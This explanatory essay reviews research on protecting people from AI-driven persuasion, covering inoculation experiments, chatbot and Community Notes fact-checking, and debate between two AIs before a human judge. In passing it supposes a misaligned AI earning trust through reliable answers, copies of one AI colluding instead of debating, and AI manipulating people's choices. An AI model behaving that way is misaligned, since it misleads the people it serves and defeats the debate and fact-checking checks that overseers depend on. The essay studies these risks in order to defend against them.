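People might be able to prepare for manipulation by practising on weakened arguments, as William McGuire proposed. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* describes a field experiment that ran 90-second videos about manipulation techniques as YouTube advertisements. The videos reached about 5.4 million users, at roughly $0.05 a view, and viewers became slightly better at recognising the techniques, by about 5 per cent on average. *Prebunking misinformation on social media* (2026) reports that a similar advertisement on Instagram still had a detectable effect five months later.

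Recognising a persuasion technique is easier than judging whether a claim is true, since honest people also appeal to fear and quote experts. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested people's ability to tell true claims from false ones written by AI. They identified common persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims, then taught these strategies to some of their 749 American participants, with a reminder that a persuasive claim isn't necessarily false. The lesson didn't significantly improve judgement overall, but it did help with unfamiliar claims, which people can least easily check against what they know.

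The results are less encouraging when the AI is already trying to persuade people. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people in total. Warning participants in advance lowered their trust in AI-generated information generally, but it didn't significantly reduce the influence of a misleading AI article. Correcting the article afterwards did reduce its influence, but only the warning and correction together eliminated it. In the cartoon-dog experiment, about 60 per cent of people followed the manipulative recommendations after a briefing, compared with 72 per cent without one. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with only 30 people in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a real benefit.

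AI may at least teach these skills well. University of Oulu's *Research* describes a 65-person study in which talking to a chatbot called Forty built more resistance to health misinformation than reading or writing about it.

### AI fact-checkers

Many people already ask AI to check what they read. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected 1,671,841 fact-check requests that users of the social network X made to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. On their sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5 per cent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 per cent. Human fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64 per cent of the time, so the chatbots were closer to human performance than they seem from their scores alone.

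When Grok and Perplexity rated the same post, one called it true and the other false 13.6 per cent of the time. These disagreements are inconvenient for users, but anyone who asks both chatbots can see that the post needs a closer look. Few people may ask both, though. Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to ask Grok, and Democrats were more likely to ask Perplexity.

If people choose their fact-checkers by party, an attacker could discredit a checker instead of trying to fool it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT was less able to correct those who had first read a short message saying it was biased against their side.

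On X's Community Notes, volunteers and AI writers add context to misleading posts, but humans judge the notes. X generally shows a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that AI writers helped increase the number of notes X shows widely by 86 per cent. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) reports that an AI writer got a larger share of its notes accepted than about 85 per cent of human writers did. An AI could still mislead the volunteers, but it would have to convince people with opposing politics.

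In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI fact-checkers could build on this system and earn trust through a good track record. They hope that AI systems that proved reliable on checkable questions could then help with more controversial ones. But a misaligned AI could also earn trust by answering checkable questions reliably.

### Two AIs and a human judge

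In debate, the method Barnes and Christiano were studying, the judge doesn't have to rely on either AI being honest. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 60 per cent of the time without help, and 88 per cent of the time when two language models that had read the story argued for the competing answers. Making the debaters more persuasive also tended to make the judges more accurate, which is encouraging for Buterin's idea of an analyser on the user's side.

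In a 2023 experiment with human debaters, Julian Michael and colleagues tested whether judges were more accurate after a debate or after hearing from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time with the debate and 74 per cent with the adviser. This suggests that a minister with two AIs should probably have them argue against each other instead of asking each for advice.

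These were favourable conditions for debate. One of the two answers was always right, the evidence was in a story of a few thousand words, and in Khan's experiment, software confirmed which quotations were genuine. A debate about whether to deploy a new AI system might depend on records that neither debater had seen. The debaters also have to oppose each other, which two copies of the same misaligned AI might not do.

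### The costs of distrust

A defence against false claims can be so strict that it also rejects true ones. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which an early version of ChatGPT checked political headlines. It identified 90 per cent of the false ones, but it expressed uncertainty about 65 per cent of the true ones and labelled another 20 per cent false. Newer models should do better, but they can still make similar mistakes. When Guo and colleagues taught Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash about persuasion strategies without adding that persuasive claims can be true, its ability to separate true claims from false ones fell by half.

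Their human participants stayed much more balanced, and believed true claims just as much after the lesson as without it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an analysis of 33 experiments that also found inoculation improved judgement without making people generally distrustful. Training people to resist manipulation therefore doesn't seem bound to make them cynical, at least when the training is careful.

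Labels give more reason to worry. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) reviews experiments in which people rated news headlines as less accurate when they were labelled as AI-written, even if the headlines were correct. The Debrief reports a study in which AI labels lowered belief in correct information and raised belief in misinformation. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites work showing that when only some items carry a warning, people find the rest more credible, even after someone explains how the labelling works.

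People who know that AI can fake evidence can dismiss real evidence as fake. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris had used AI to fake a picture of a crowd at a Detroit airport. Thousands of people had been there, and journalists had filmed them. An executive or official recorded doing something wrong could also claim that the recording was fake, and this claim would become more believable as fakes improved.

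MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that people facing an AI able to argue for anything might become stubborn about arguments in general. They think the biggest danger may be that society then ignores important new truths, like heliocentrism and evolution, which upset the existing order but were correct. An AI that discovered something equally important could have trouble getting anyone to listen, even if it was honest.

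The blogger Scott Alexander described his own version of this habit in a 2013 essay and called it "epistemic learned helplessness". He had found Immanuel Velikovsky's theories about ancient history convincing, though experts consider them nonsense. He then read a rebuttal and found that convincing too, and then Velikovsky's reply to it. Alexander concluded that in a field he knew little about, finding an argument convincing was poor evidence that it was right, so he would do better to stick with the experts. He thought most people were wise to behave this way, though he still trusted his own reasoning on most subjects.

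That habit is a good protection against a brilliant manipulator, as long as the experts are reliable. It becomes dangerous if they all consult the same AI, or if they are wrong and somebody outside the field has noticed. People who retreat to a few trusted sources run a similar risk, because an AI that influenced those sources would reach everyone who relied on them. Buterin's more fragmented internet would make it harder for an AI to reach so many people this way, but also harder for a single warning to reach everyone.

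Alexander later co-wrote *AI 2027*, which presents a long chain of reasoning about events that nobody has experienced. Someone with learned helplessness would probably dismiss both it and Buterin's reply. They might also dismiss a laboratory's report that its model had attacked somebody's computers, and an auditor's report that the problem was fixed, even if both were accurate. They would keep their existing beliefs about AI, whether they thought it was harmless or already out of control.
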